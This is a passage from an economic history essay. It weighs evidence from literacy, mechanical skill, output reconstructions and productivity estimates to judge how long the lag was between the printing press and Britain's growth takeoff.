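Coverage is also a problem. Only one of the four databases, Dimensions, has records from before 1800, and the researchers use statistical estimates for the earlier years of the other three. In the physical and technical sciences, growth jumps from 3.29 percent a year before 1793 to 22.78 percent between 1793 and 1810. Bornmann and colleagues do not explain this jump. Since Europe was at war for most of those years, a change in what the databases cover seems more likely than a sudden burst of research. The faster growth after 1815 is more credible, because the accumulated total was by then too large to grow at 5.62 percent without a real rise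 in annual output.

### Science and British productivity

Madsen tests whether science and education were associated with higher output per person in Britain between 1270 and 2009. The explanatory variables include average years of schooling, a stock of significant inventions, the number of noted scientists in nearby countries, and capital and land per person. Each invention adds one to the stock, which shrinks by one percent a year to account for old knowledge becoming obsolete.

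A 10 percent larger stock of inventions is associated with nearly 4 percent higher output per person, and an additional year of schooling with about 9 percent higher output per person. Madsen concludes that scientific knowledge and education were both important for British growth.

The result for inventions depends on which income estimates Madsen uses for 1600 to 1900, the period that matters most. The link is strong with estimates based on what the economy produced, but small and statistically insignificant with Gregory Clark's estimates, which are based on what people earned. Economic historians still disagree about which series is better, so the regression cannot show whether inventions drove the takeoff.

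Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because inventions and incomes both rose over seven centuries and a richer country can support more inventors. The annual figures also contain less information than one would expect from their number. For years before the mid-nineteenth century, Madsen estimates enrolment by multiplying the number of known schools by an assumed number of pupils per school, which rises steadily from 1160. The estimate of capital before 1760 is a count of oxen and horses, scaled up to the whole economy.

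Madsen and Murtin's later paper, *British economic growth since 1270* (2017), ranks education as the most important driver of income growth, ahead of the stock of knowledge. Yet by Madsen's own figures, average schooling fell between 1750 and 1820, while Britain was industrialising. A rise in schooling therefore cannot have started the takeoff, though education may have helped growth over the long run.

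### When science began to grow quickly

Printing did not noticeably speed up the growth of the academic profession. De la Croix and colleagues count 672 active scholars in 1400, 1,065 in 1500, 1,776 in 1600 and 2,757 in 1700, which is growth of about half a percent a year in each century. Growth was faster after 1650, as academies spread. Some of that faster growth is an artefact, because academy members usually kept their membership for life while professors left their posts. But Madsen's measure of the stock of British inventions also grew markedly in the seventeenth century, and the first scientific journals appeared in the 1660s.

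The best argument for an earlier date is that, according to Madsen's figures, the number of noted scientists in continental Western Europe rose steeply between 1400 and 1500. But the starting number was small, so adding a modest number of names could produce a steep rise.

Scientific output probably began to grow quickly around 1650. Counting from then rather than from 1450 shortens the lag from about 350 years to about 150, if the lag ends when output per person accelerated around 1800. Income per head was already growing before that acceleration. *British economic growth* puts its growth at 0.20 percent a year in England from 1270 to 1700 and 0.48 percent in Britain from 1700 to 1870. There is no lag if it is measured to the earlier rise in productivity instead.

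Someone who looked only at journals could date the start of rapid growth in scientific output as late as 1815, after the economic takeoff had begun. There would then be no lag to explain, but also much less reason to think that science caused the takeoff. Bornmann and colleagues treat money mainly as something that science needs, and a country that was growing richer could pay for more science.

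## Literacy, numeracy and technical skill

Few of the people who built Britain's early machines wrote books or joined academies, so counts of books and scholars mostly miss them. Historians instead measure their skills from signatures, which show who could write; reported ages, which show who could count; and lists of occupations and apprentices. As Britain industrialised, workers in the new industrial counties moved into more skilled jobs, but English literacy barely rose.

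### Signatures

The usual test of literacy is whether people signed a marriage register or legal document with their name or a mark. Schools usually taught reading before writing, so this test misses some people who could read. It also counts people who could write their name and little else.

*Literacy Rates in Early Modernity* (2025) quotes a figure from the economic historian Robert Allen that fewer than 10 percent of Europeans were literate in 1500. Comparable signature data for that period hardly exist, as A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen point out, so any ranking of England, the Netherlands, Sweden and Italy in 1500 depends on indirect estimates. By about 1800, more than 60 percent of men could sign their names in north-western Europe, which includes England and the Netherlands, but fewer than 20 percent could in parts of Italy. Signature rates in Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden had risen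 during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Italy had been one of the leading producers of books per head in the fifteenth century, so an early start in printing did not guarantee mass literacy.

De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf's *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution* uses the marriage registers of 1841 to measure literacy among English people born between about 1806 and 1816. In the north, about three in four men and two in three women could sign their names, compared with 60 to 70 percent of men and 50 to 60 percent of women in the south. In parts of the industrial Midlands, only one woman in three could. In England and Wales as a whole, 32.6 percent of grooms and 48.9 percent of brides could not sign in 1841–45, according to official figures quoted in Vincent's *The Modern History of Literacy*. Those shares did not fall to about 1 percent until 1913, more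 than a century after the growth takeoff.

### A literacy series calculated from books

Our World in Data distributes a widely used series of European literacy rates for 1451–1800. Buringh and van Zanden calculated it from book consumption per head, book prices and their assumed demand elasticity of 1.4, rather than from signatures. They reasoned that if people bought more books than lower prices alone could explain, more people must have been able to read.

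The estimated rise in literacy depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand for books. With a fortyfold rise in books per head and a 90 percent fall in their price, an elasticity of 1.4 implies that literacy rose 1.6-fold. At an elasticity of 1, literacy would have quadrupled, and at 1.6 it would not have risen. The value of 1.4 comes from modern economic research, and sixteenth-century buyers may have responded to prices differently.

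The series is therefore not independent of the book counts. A rise in both would not be evidence that printing spread literacy, and a finding that the series predicts economic growth would mostly repeat the finding that books predict growth.

### Age heaping

People who do not know their exact age tend to give a round number, such as 40 or 45. Demographers call this age heaping, and economic historians use it to estimate basic numeracy in places without good signature records. The standard measure is the Whipple index:

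W = 100 × (people whose reported age ends in 0 or 5) ÷ (one-fifth of all people counted)

Researchers apply it to a range of ages in which each final digit occurs equally often, such as 23 to 62. If everyone reports their true age, about a fifth of the answers end in 0 or 5 and the index is 100. If everyone rounds, it is 500. A simple conversion gives the estimated percentage of people who report their exact age:

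(500 − W) ÷ 4

Suppose a census lists 1,000 people aged 23 to 62, and 320 of them report an age ending in 0 or 5. The index is 320 as a percentage of one-fifth of the total, or 160, and the estimated share who know their age is 85 percent. This implies that 150 people rounded their age and that a fifth of the other 850, or 170, really had an age ending in 0 or 5, which together make 320.

Knowing one's age is a very low standard of numeracy, and a clerk who corrected people's answers could make a population look more numerate than it was. Literacy rates are similarly limited because, as de Pleijt and colleagues observe, they do not distinguish a factory hand who can read from an engineer.

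### Practical mathematics

More advanced numerical skills spread through teachers, textbooks and workshops. Kelly and Ó Gráda argue in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022) that historians have separated scientists too sharply from artisans. A large group between the two, known at the time as mathematical practitioners, taught applied mathematics, wrote textbooks and made instruments for navigators and surveyors. Many did more than one of these jobs. Galileo, for example, earned a considerable share of his income by teaching military engineering and making instruments. Edmund Gunter, a professor in London, marked logarithms on a ruler so that sailors could do trigonometry by adding and subtracting lengths.

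In an earlier version of the article, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2020) count 1,406 applied mathematics titles published in English between the 1520s and the 1740s, excluding reprints. Hardly any appeared in the mid-sixteenth century, but a century later there were more than 100 new titles per decade. Some of this rise reflects the general growth of printing, since English book production grew about thirtyfold between the early 1500s and the late 1600s. Still, one kind of useful knowledge was spreading in print a century before books on technology became common.

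Kelly and Ó Gráda think practical mathematics helped industry in two ways, one of which was by training workers. The cotton spinner John Kennedy recalled that the water frame, a spinning machine with metal rollers and gears, created demand for watchmakers and instrument makers. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clockmakers. Such testimony shows that mill owners wanted these skills, but not how much slower mechanisation would have been without them.

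The other way was by improving precision. Astronomers needed finely cut screws to aim their telescopes, and instrument makers learned to produce them. Engineers later used similar screws to set machine tools, which cut metal parts. Making a flat metal surface by hand cost 12 shillings a square foot, while a planing machine did it for a penny, or 1/144 of the price. Most of these tools date from 1820 to 1840, too late to have started the takeoff, though they may have sustained it.

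The accuracy of astronomical instruments improved quickly for centuries. Kelly and Ó Gráda put the gain at 10,000-fold in one passage and 100,000-fold in another, which works out to between 2.7 and 3.3 percent a year over the roughly 350 years they consider. That is faster than output per person has grown in Britain since the takeoff. But instrument making, like printing, was too small a trade to affect national output directly.

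Practical mathematics alone was not enough to produce a takeoff. Spain set the European standard in navigation in the mid-sixteenth century, but its tightly controlled pilot training soon fell behind. France later had better science than England but at most a third as many known instrument makers, despite having three times the population. Kelly and Ó Gráda attribute this shortage partly to restrictive guilds.

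### Counting skilled workers

Apprenticeship records are the most direct evidence of technical training, but they leave out many workers. The London Clockmakers' Company registered about 100 new apprentices a year in the early eighteenth century and about 200 in the late eighteenth. Kelly and Ó Gráda found 269 watchmakers in the marriage registers of Prescot, near Liverpool, but only 56 of them appear in the company's records. They estimate from the ages of watchmakers in the 1851 census that England trained about twice as many watchmakers around 1800 as the company registered.

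Technical skill may also have begun to grow well before printing. In *The Wheels of Change*, Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2022) propose that the high quality of British artisans owed much to a medieval English economy that was more technically advanced than most people believe. If so, 1450 is too late a starting date for this kind of knowledge.

### Mechanical skill in English counties

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, test which features of English counties predict where industry grew between the 1760s and the 1830s. They find that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, and that literacy, banks and nearby coal explain little of the difference between counties.

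An earlier version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), compares the share of men working in textiles in 41 counties in 1831. No census recorded occupations before the factories arrived, so the paper measures a county's mechanical skill by the share of mechanics and toolmakers among men born there who were aged 60 to 69 in the 1851 census. Most of these men would have started training around the late 1790s. For wages, the paper uses what farm labourers earned in the 1760s.

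Skill, wages, market access and latitude together explain 70 percent of the variation in textile employment. Adding literacy and several other variables gives the following estimated elasticities for the textile share.

| Variable | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical skill, 1790s | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Farm wages, 1760s | −6.7 | 3.0 |
| Literacy, about 1800 | −1.4 | 2.0 |

A county with 10 percent more mechanics would have a textile share about 24 percent larger, and one with 10 percent higher wages would have a share about 47 percent smaller. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and lost the industry to West Yorkshire.

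The wage result counts against the theory that expensive labour drove English employers to mechanise. But it compares English counties only with each other, so employers throughout England could still have had more reason to mechanise than employers abroad. Kelly and colleagues argue, however, that English workers were productive enough to be no more expensive than French ones.

The evidence that literacy did not matter is weaker than the evidence that mechanical skill did. Kelly and colleagues measure literacy by the share of convicts who were literate, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its elasticity runs from about −5.5 to 2.7. Literacy could therefore have had as large an effect as mechanical skill and still have gone undetected.

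Industrial growth may also have produced the mechanics counted in the measure of skill. A man who trained as a millwright in the 1790s might call himself a mechanic in 1851 because a cotton mill had since hired him to build machines. To address this, Kelly and colleagues predict each county's skill from the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which were lower where many masters competed for apprentices. The estimated effect of skill rises from 2.1 to 3.2, though it becomes less precise. This makes it harder to dismiss skill as merely a result of industrialisation, but low fees might also reflect other advantages that Lancashire had before the factories.

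Mechanical skill does not predict employment in shoemaking, woodworking and other trades that had barely mechanised. This is what one would expect if skill mattered because of machines. It also does not predict employment in metalworking, which grew near coal and in the old metal districts of the West Midlands.

Low-wage counties did not stay poor. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 percent in industrialising counties and by 15 to 25 percent in farming counties, while prices rose by about half. Real wages therefore rose by roughly 20 to 27 percent in the industrialising counties and fell by 17 to 23 percent in the farming ones. The national average was flat despite substantial gains in the places that used the new machines.

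### Steam engines and worker skills

De Pleijt and colleagues study whether new technology changed workers' skills, rather than the reverse. They compare the number of steam engines per person installed in English counties by 1800 with the jobs of 2.6 million men in baptism registers from 1813 to 1820. A standard classification sorts the jobs by the education and training they required. Labourers count as unskilled, weavers as lower-skilled, carpenters as medium-skilled and engineers as highly skilled.

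Counties with more engines had fewer unskilled workers and more mechanics and engineers. Because skilled workers might have attracted the engines, de Pleijt and colleagues use the share of each county covered by coal-bearing types of rock to predict its number of engines. They estimate that going from no engines to 0.44 per 1,000 people, the level in the West Riding of Yorkshire, reduced the share of workers who were unskilled by 13 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent.

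De Pleijt and colleagues also calculate that one more engine meant about 295 fewer unskilled workers. They appear to have applied the 13 points to the whole population, although the data cover only adult men. If adult men were a quarter of the population, the figure would be about 75.

The rise in skill mostly reflects people leaving farm labour for factory jobs. A labourer who became a weaver moved up a skill category even if the new job was monotonous and required no schooling. Factories could also have replaced skilled craftsmen at the same time, as the older view holds.

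Using coal-bearing rock to estimate the effect of steam engines on skills is reasonable only if the rock affected skills through steam engines alone. But Kelly and colleagues argue that cheap coal had supported metalworking for centuries, and that metalworking produced skilled artisans. De Pleijt and colleagues find that coal-rich counties did not have significantly more apprentices in the early eighteenth century, but their count covers apprentices in general and could miss a concentration of metalworkers. Some of the skill they attribute to steam may therefore have predated the engines. Skilled mechanics and machines probably each increased the supply of the other.

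### Why English literacy stagnated

The same increase in steam engines, however, reduced the number of primary schools per person by an estimated 64 percent and widened the gap between male and female literacy by 11 percentage points. De Pleijt and colleagues find no significant effect on male literacy.

There are several likely reasons. Mills employed women and children, so families gave up wages by keeping a child in school. Many of the new jobs did not require reading, and workers learned mechanical skills from a master rather than in a classroom. Schools may also have failed to keep up with population growth. Lancashire's population more than quadrupled between 1761 and 1831, according to Kelly and colleagues, while neighbouring Westmorland, which had no steam engines, had five times as many schools per person. The county comparison cannot separate these reasons.

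Literacy stagnated and, in Madsen's figures, average schooling fell, which is strong evidence that an expansion of mass schooling did not set off the takeoff. If it had, industrial counties should have had more schools than farming counties, but they had fewer. Allen's *Progress and Poverty in Early Modern Europe* (2003) similarly finds that the spread of literacy played no major role in European development between 1300 and 1800. A'Hearn and colleagues object that Allen had to use town size as a stand-in for human capital, which could hide a real effect.

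Literacy may still have been a precondition. More than half of Englishmen could probably sign their names by the time factories appeared, and that may have been enough to supply the clerks, managers and engineers that industry needed. The relationship between schooling and machines also differed elsewhere. In nineteenth-century France, areas with more steam engines had more schools and higher literacy, according to research that de Pleijt and colleagues cite.

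## When output per person and productivity began to grow

Books, scholars and skills are evidence of what Europeans knew, but measuring the lag also requires knowing when they began to produce more. Nobody kept national accounts in the fifteenth century, so economic historians have had to reconstruct them from farm records, wages and prices.

### Reconstructing output before 1800

Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and colleagues (2015) estimated Britain's output between 1270 and 1870 by adding up estimates for each sector of the economy. For medieval farming, they used accounts that manors kept year after year. For the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, they used probate inventories, which list a dead farmer's crops and animals. Broadberry and Lennard (2023) point out in *European Business Cycles and Economic Growth, 1300-2000* that each farm appears in these inventories only once. This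 exaggerates the year-to-year swings in estimated output between about 1550 and 1720, but the long-run trend is more reliable.

The Dutch and Swedish figures also come from adding up production, though few records survive from before 1500. For France, Italy, Spain and several other countries, historians infer output from wages and prices. Ridolfi and Nuvolari (2020), in *L’Histoire Immobile?*, do this for France with more than 26,000 observations of wages and 46,000 of prices. They first estimate how much farm produce each person consumed:

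c = W^x × F^y × M^z

Here c is consumption of farm goods per person and W is the real daily wage. F is the price of farm goods and M the price of manufactures, both relative to prices in general. The exponents measure how strongly consumption responds to each variable. If x is 0.5, a one percent rise in wages increases consumption by about half a percent. Adjusting consumption for imports and exports gives farm output.

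Ridolfi and Nuvolari then calculate total output per person by dividing farm output per person by farming's share of the economy. They estimate that share from the number of farm workers and their relative wages. If farm output is worth $60 a person and farming makes up 60 percent of the economy, total output is $100 a person. If farming's share then falls to 50 percent while farm output stays at $60, total output must have risen to $120.

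This method can miss growth. If weavers began to make more cloth in a day, the estimate would not change unless wages or prices changed or people left farming. Ridolfi and Nuvolari themselves regard the results as "conjectural estimates". But *The Characteristics of Modern Economic Growth Revisited* (Broadberry, 2016) reports that Leandro Prados de la Escosura applied the wage-based method to Britain and Holland and got results similar to those from adding up production. The choice of method is therefore unlikely to explain why these two countries seem to have grown while others did not.

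### Which countries stagnated

*Accounting for the Great Divergence* (Broadberry 2021) gives the following figures for output per person in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries and over time. At $400 a year, nearly everyone lives at bare subsistence.

| Country | 1450 | 1600 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,011 | 1,077 | 1,563 | 2,080 | 2,997 |
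| Netherlands | 1,102 | 1,825 | 1,849 | 1,974 | 2,397 |
| Italy | 1,657 | 1,224 | 1,344 | 1,327 | 1,306 |

British output per person barely changed between 1450 and 1600. It was still only $1,055 in 1650, then rose by almost half in fifty years, or about 0.8 percent a year, slightly faster than from 1800 to 1850. But the population was shrinking in the late seventeenth century, which left more land for each person, whereas it was growing rapidly in the early nineteenth century. Britain had not previously combined such fast growth in output per person and population, which is a good reason to date the takeoff to around 1800.

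Dutch output per person rose by two-thirds between 1450 and 1600, but by only 8 percent over the next two centuries. Italian output per person fell by a quarter before 1600 and did not recover. However, Italian output per person was unusually high in 1450 because the Black Death had left fewer people to share the land. It was $1,466 in 1300, before the plague.

In Spain, output per person rose from the 1460s to the 1590s and then fell until the 1680s, according to Broadberry. It was much steadier in France. Ridolfi and Nuvolari find that France and England had about the same output per person until the second half of the seventeenth century, when England pulled ahead. Swedish output per person also had no upward trend before 1800.

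"Stagnation" is therefore a fair description of France, and of Britain between 1450 and 1650, but not of Spain, which grew for more than a century and then declined for almost a century, or of the Netherlands, which grew early and then stalled.

These differences do not match differences in book production. In the second half of the sixteenth century, Spain printed 4.3 books per thousand inhabitants and Italy printed 51, yet output per person was rising in Spain and falling in Italy. Spaniards also read imported books, so the gap in readership was probably smaller.

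All these figures are uncertain. Historians put the margin of error for Dutch output at 15 to 25 percent before 1510 and 5 to 15 percent from 1510 to 1650. If the British figures are no more accurate, the estimated 7 percent rise between 1450 and 1600 could have been a small fall or a 20 percent rise. The estimates can rule out a doubling of British incomes in the first 150 years of printing, but not a modest gain.

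Broadberry and Lennard use annual figures for nine European countries to examine how growth became sustained. Before the nineteenth century, output per person fell about as often as it rose. By the second half of the twentieth century it rose in almost 90 percent of years. Growth in the good years was no faster than it had been before 1700, so the improvement came from fewer and milder bad years. They date this change to the end of the eighteenth century in their 2023 paper, but to the nineteenth century in the journal version (Broadberry and Lennard 2024).

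This finding partly reflects how slow early growth was. When output grows by an average of 0.2 percent a year and a bad harvest can cut it by several percent, output will fall in nearly half of all years. Still, the finding suggests that an explanation of the lag should cover why countries such as Spain lost their gains as well as why gains were rare.

### Measuring productivity from wages and population

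Since population growth can hide productivity gains, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity from records of English wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for these centuries. Their starting point is a labour demand curve, which relates the wage that employers will pay to the number of workers:

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the real wage, a is productivity and l is the amount of labour, all in logarithms. The constant φ reflects the fixed quantity of land, and α is the percentage by which wages fall when the amount of labour grows by one percent. While productivity is constant, wages and population move along a single downward-sloping line. A rise in productivity shifts the line upwards, so employers can pay the same number of workers more.

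For more than three centuries, English wages fell when population grew and rose when it shrank, and the relationship between the two stayed about the same. Between 1250 and 1300, population grew and wages fell. Repeated plagues then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose steeply. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown much between 1300 and 1630, wages in 1630 should have been higher. After 1630, wages were higher than before at any given population.

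Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death to estimate the slope of the line because it killed workers for reasons that had little to do with changes in productivity. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, when a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague. This gives an α of 0.70, which means that a 32 percent fall in population raises wages by about 31 percent if productivity stays the same. If wages rose by 40 percent after such a fall, productivity must have grown by about 7 percent.

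The same calculation gives a productivity estimate for every decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. Bouscasse and colleagues then filter out temporary changes, such as those due to weather, and allow the average growth rate to change twice. They fix the later change at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimate from the data when, between 1550 and 1800, the earlier one occurred.

The most likely date for the earlier change is 1600, but this is far from certain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that productivity growth began before 1640 is 59 percent, and that it began before 1680 is 73 percent. 1600 is also the most likely date in more detailed versions.

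The table shows average productivity growth in percent per decade. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent credible intervals, which have a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate if the model is correct.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital added | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
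| Main version, in which land becomes less important after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

All three versions show no growth before 1600 and some afterwards, but they differ in how much productivity accelerated in the nineteenth century. In the simplest version, everything that raised wages, other than a change in population, counts as productivity. In the main version, coal, which made the economy less dependent on land, accounts for much of the later growth.

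At 2 percent per decade, productivity grows by about 49 percent over two centuries, so English producers in 1800 could make about half as much again as in 1600 with the same labour, land and capital. The credible interval for the total gain is 22 to 119 percent. Over a working life of forty years, the gain was only about 8 percent, which a bad harvest could easily hide. From 1810 to 1860, productivity grew by 5 percent per decade, adding another 28 percent in fifty years.

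Decade-by-decade estimates show English productivity falling between 1450 and 1600, so they provide no evidence that printing raised it in its first 150 years. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is not enough to show this, because it is an average that begins in 1250, and growth after 1450 could have offset an earlier decline.

Bouscasse and colleagues get similar results when they use the wages of farm labourers or craftsmen instead of unskilled builders, and when they use different population estimates for the years before 1540. Their assumption that wages reflect what an additional worker produced is a more difficult problem. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay workers, wages would rise and the model would count this as productivity growth. The bias should be small if the change was slow.

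Productivity also reflects much besides knowledge, including trade and institutions. Broadberry estimates, for example, that productivity in Holland grew by 0.78 percent a year from 1540 to 1620 and then fell by 0.95 percent a year until 1665, a total drop of about 35 percent. Wars, trade barriers or errors in the data are much more plausible explanations for this fall than a loss of knowledge.

### Clark's estimates

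Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. In Gregory Clark's series, by contrast, they report that it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

Clark calculates productivity from payments to workers, landowners and owners of capital. If an economy produces more from the same resources, the owners of those resources can earn more, so a weighted average of real wages, rents and returns on capital should rise with productivity. After the Black Death, for example, low rents should offset high wages in this average, because land was plentiful and workers were scarce. But if the rent figures are wrong or wages have too much weight, the effect of the plague on wages will look like a change in productivity.

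Clark's series changes a great deal before 1600. Clark acknowledged that, unless they are measurement errors, these movements imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy. In the version published in 2010, a mistake that Clark later corrected made productivity drop by about 22 percent between the 1540s and the 1550s. The corrected series still shows no net gain by the mid-nineteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to differences in the payments to land, labour and capital, and in the weights on them.

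Their series is more plausible than Clark's. The economic historian Robert Allen, using a different method, estimated that productivity in English farming was 162 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Farming was still a large part of the economy, so overall productivity is unlikely to have stayed the same.

The two series differ mainly before 1600. Clark's falls steeply between 1450 and 1600 and returns to its fifteenth-century level by the mid-nineteenth century, so both series show growth at some point after 1600. They differ on whether this growth raised England above its earlier level or only restored it.

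### Growth since 1270

The British output estimates that Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues published in 2015 suggest that growth began long before printing. Output per person rose from $651 in 1280 to $2,080 in 1800, or about 0.2 percent a year on average, with long periods of no growth. It rose by 40 percent between 1348 and 1400, as the plague reduced the population, and did not rise much again until after 1650.

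The plague cannot explain all of the first increase. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that productivity grew by 0.25 percent a year between the 1340s and the 1400s. They suggest that expensive labour encouraged clothmakers to adopt water-powered fulling mills, which pounded woollen cloth to thicken it. Many clothmakers also moved to the countryside, where rivers ran faster and urban guilds could not restrict their work. Within half a century, England went from exporting mainly raw wool to exporting cloth. But productivity fell again in the early fifteenth century, so the economy was not growing steadily when printing arrived.

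Broadberry and Zhai's estimates for the years after printing began seem too pessimistic. They calculate that productivity fell by 0.19 percent a year between the 1450s and the 1640s, a total decline of about 30 percent. British workers are unlikely to have become so much less effective while schooling and trade were expanding. Broadberry and Zhai probably overestimate how much additional schooling and longer working years contributed to output.

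Bouscasse and colleagues do not subtract schooling, and their main version does not subtract longer working years either. Adding both back to Broadberry and Zhai's figures turns a decline of 0.19 percent a year into growth of about 0.07 percent a year, or 0.7 percent per decade. This is within the credible interval that Bouscasse and colleagues give for the years before 1600, so the two studies are compatible.

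They also disagree less than they seem to about when productivity growth began, because the evidence cannot clearly distinguish a start in 1600 from one in the 1640s. Broadberry and Zhai treat the years from the 1450s to the 1640s as a single period, so their 190-year average would not separately show growth that began in 1600. The simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model gives about a 40 percent chance that growth began in 1640 or later.

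Estimates of later growth also depend heavily on how researchers measure and weight inputs. Broadberry put British productivity growth between the 1690s and the 1830s at 0.16 percent a year in 2021, and Broadberry and Zhai put it at 0.31 percent in 2025. Output growth was the same in both studies, but Broadberry and Zhai measured human capital by years of education instead of literacy, and gave more weight to land and less to capital. Over 140 years, the lower rate compounds to a gain of 25 percent and the higher one to 54 percent.

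### When workers left farming

Occupational evidence provides a check that does not depend on wages. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi found in 2018 that the share of English workers in farming was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long, steep fall around 1600. They also found that output per worker began to rise at about the same time in farming, industry and services. This result is less independent because it uses the output figures of Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues.

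Broadberry gives these figures for the percentage of workers in farming:

| Country | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 58 | no estimate | 39 | 32 |
| Netherlands | 57 | 49 | 42 | 41 |
| Italy | 62 | 60 | 59 | 58 |
| Spain | 65 | 63 | 63 | 64 |

In 1500, it took 58 farm workers in England to feed every 100 workers and their families. By 1700 it took 39, so each farm worker was feeding about 49 percent more people. Food imports alone cannot explain this, because England did not rely on large grain imports until well into the nineteenth century. Some of the increase may have come from people eating less or farm workers working more days, rather than from better farming. But such a large shift would be hard to explain if productivity had not risen at all.

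The Dutch also imported grain, so the share of their workers in farming could fall without a similar improvement in how they grew food. In Italy and Spain the share hardly changed in three centuries. Spain's economy grew in the sixteenth century, but the way its people earned a living barely changed, which may help explain why the growth did not last.

### How long the lag was

Measured from the start of printing around 1450, these estimates give very different lengths for the lag.

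| Evidence | When growth began | Length of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's productivity series, compared with its fifteenth-century level | No net gain by about 1850 | at least 400 years |
| British output per person, first lasting rise after printing | about 1650 | about 200 years |
| Broadberry and Zhai's productivity estimates for Britain | 1640s | about 190 years |
| Bouscasse and colleagues' productivity estimates for England | about 1600 | about 150 years |
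| Dutch productivity | about 1540 | about 90 years |
| British output per person since 1270 | before printing | none |

The longest and shortest estimates of the lag are the least useful for judging the effects of printing. Clark's series gives a long lag because it starts from a high point that may not have existed. Measuring growth from 1270 gives no lag only because it includes gains that England made before Gutenberg. Output per person was nearly flat for the first two centuries after printing began. The Dutch lag is short, but Dutch productivity soon fell back.

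The best estimate of the lag in England is 150 to 200 years if it ends when productivity began to grow. The case for 350 years depends on the faster growth of output per person around 1800. In the main version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, productivity growth rose only from 2 percent per decade to 5 percent in 1810, a date they chose in advance. Productivity growth may have increased gradually over the eighteenth century, in which case no single date marks the end of the lag.

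## Whether better measurement would remove the lag

Estimates of when growth began rely on records of output, wages and prices, which could miss real gains. If people in 1600 lived much better than people in 1450 in ways these records leave out, part of the lag would be measurement error. Economists have tried to value several likely omissions: cheaper light, better watches, printed books, and the sugar, tea and coffee that reached Europe from overseas. Their corrections raise estimates of eighteenth-century growth somewhat but add almost nothing to estimates for the first 150 years after Gutenberg.

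### What a fixed basket leaves out

Historians convert money wages into real wages by dividing them by the cost of a basket of goods. A well-known English index, by Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins, uses fixed weights for seven centuries. Food makes up 70 percent of the basket, and grain prices affect the result more than any others. Hersh and Voth (2022) argue in *Sweet Diversity* that such indices hide a substantial rise in European living standards before 1800.

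If a labourer's wage and the cost of the basket both double between 1600 and 1800, the index shows no gain. But the labourer of 1800 can drink sweet tea, which English shops did not sell in 1600, and may own a watch that keeps better time than a rich man's did then.

New goods make an index understate growth. Tea has no effect on the index until somebody adds it to the basket, and by then much of the fall in its price may already have happened. Even then, the index reflects only changes in the price of tea, not the benefit of being able to buy it at all.

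Better quality also makes the index understate growth. If this year's watch costs as much as last year's but keeps better time, the buyer gains but the index doesn't change. A decline in quality would make the index overstate growth.

Fixed quantities can distort growth in either direction, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. A basket based on purchases at the start of a period gives these goods too little weight and understates growth, while one based on purchases at the end overstates it. Hersh and Voth cite Loschky, who recalculated the Phelps Brown and Hopkins series in 1980 using the quantities people bought in each later period. In his version, real wages regained their post-plague peak by the mid-eighteenth century, a hundred years earlier than in the original.

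Clark's wage series, which Bouscasse and colleagues use, applies spending shares from the 1790s to every period. It already includes some of the benefit of cheaper sugar and tea, so adding the full benefit to estimates that use his wages would count part of it twice.

### Light

A price index treats candles, oil lamps and light bulbs as different goods, although people buy all of them for light. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus 1994) instead estimates the price of light itself, per lumen-hour. An ordinary candle gives off about 12 lumen-hours in an hour. Nordhaus finds that conventional indices overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 between 1800 and 1992, or by 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year.

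Nearly all the progress in lighting came after the lag. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's estimate that lighting became only 0.04 percent more efficient a year until the early 1800s, and 3.5 percent a year from then until 1992. At the earlier rate, efficiency would have risen by about 15 percent during the 350 years of the lag, a gain that took only four years at the later rate.

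The working time needed to buy light fell abruptly after 1800. According to Nordhaus's figures, cited in Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, a worker in 1800 had to work about 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a candle gives in 80 hours. By 1900 the same light took 13 minutes of work, and by 1992 less than half a second. Correcting growth estimates for light therefore leaves growth before 1800 almost unchanged and makes growth after 1800 faster.

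### Watches

Watches improved much earlier. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith used them as a leading example of technical progress. He guessed that a watch movement that had cost £20 in the mid-1600s might now cost 20 shillings, or 95 percent less. *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2016) tests this claim with the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Owners told the court what their stolen goods were worth, so the records give values for more than 3,200 watches between 1685 and 1810.

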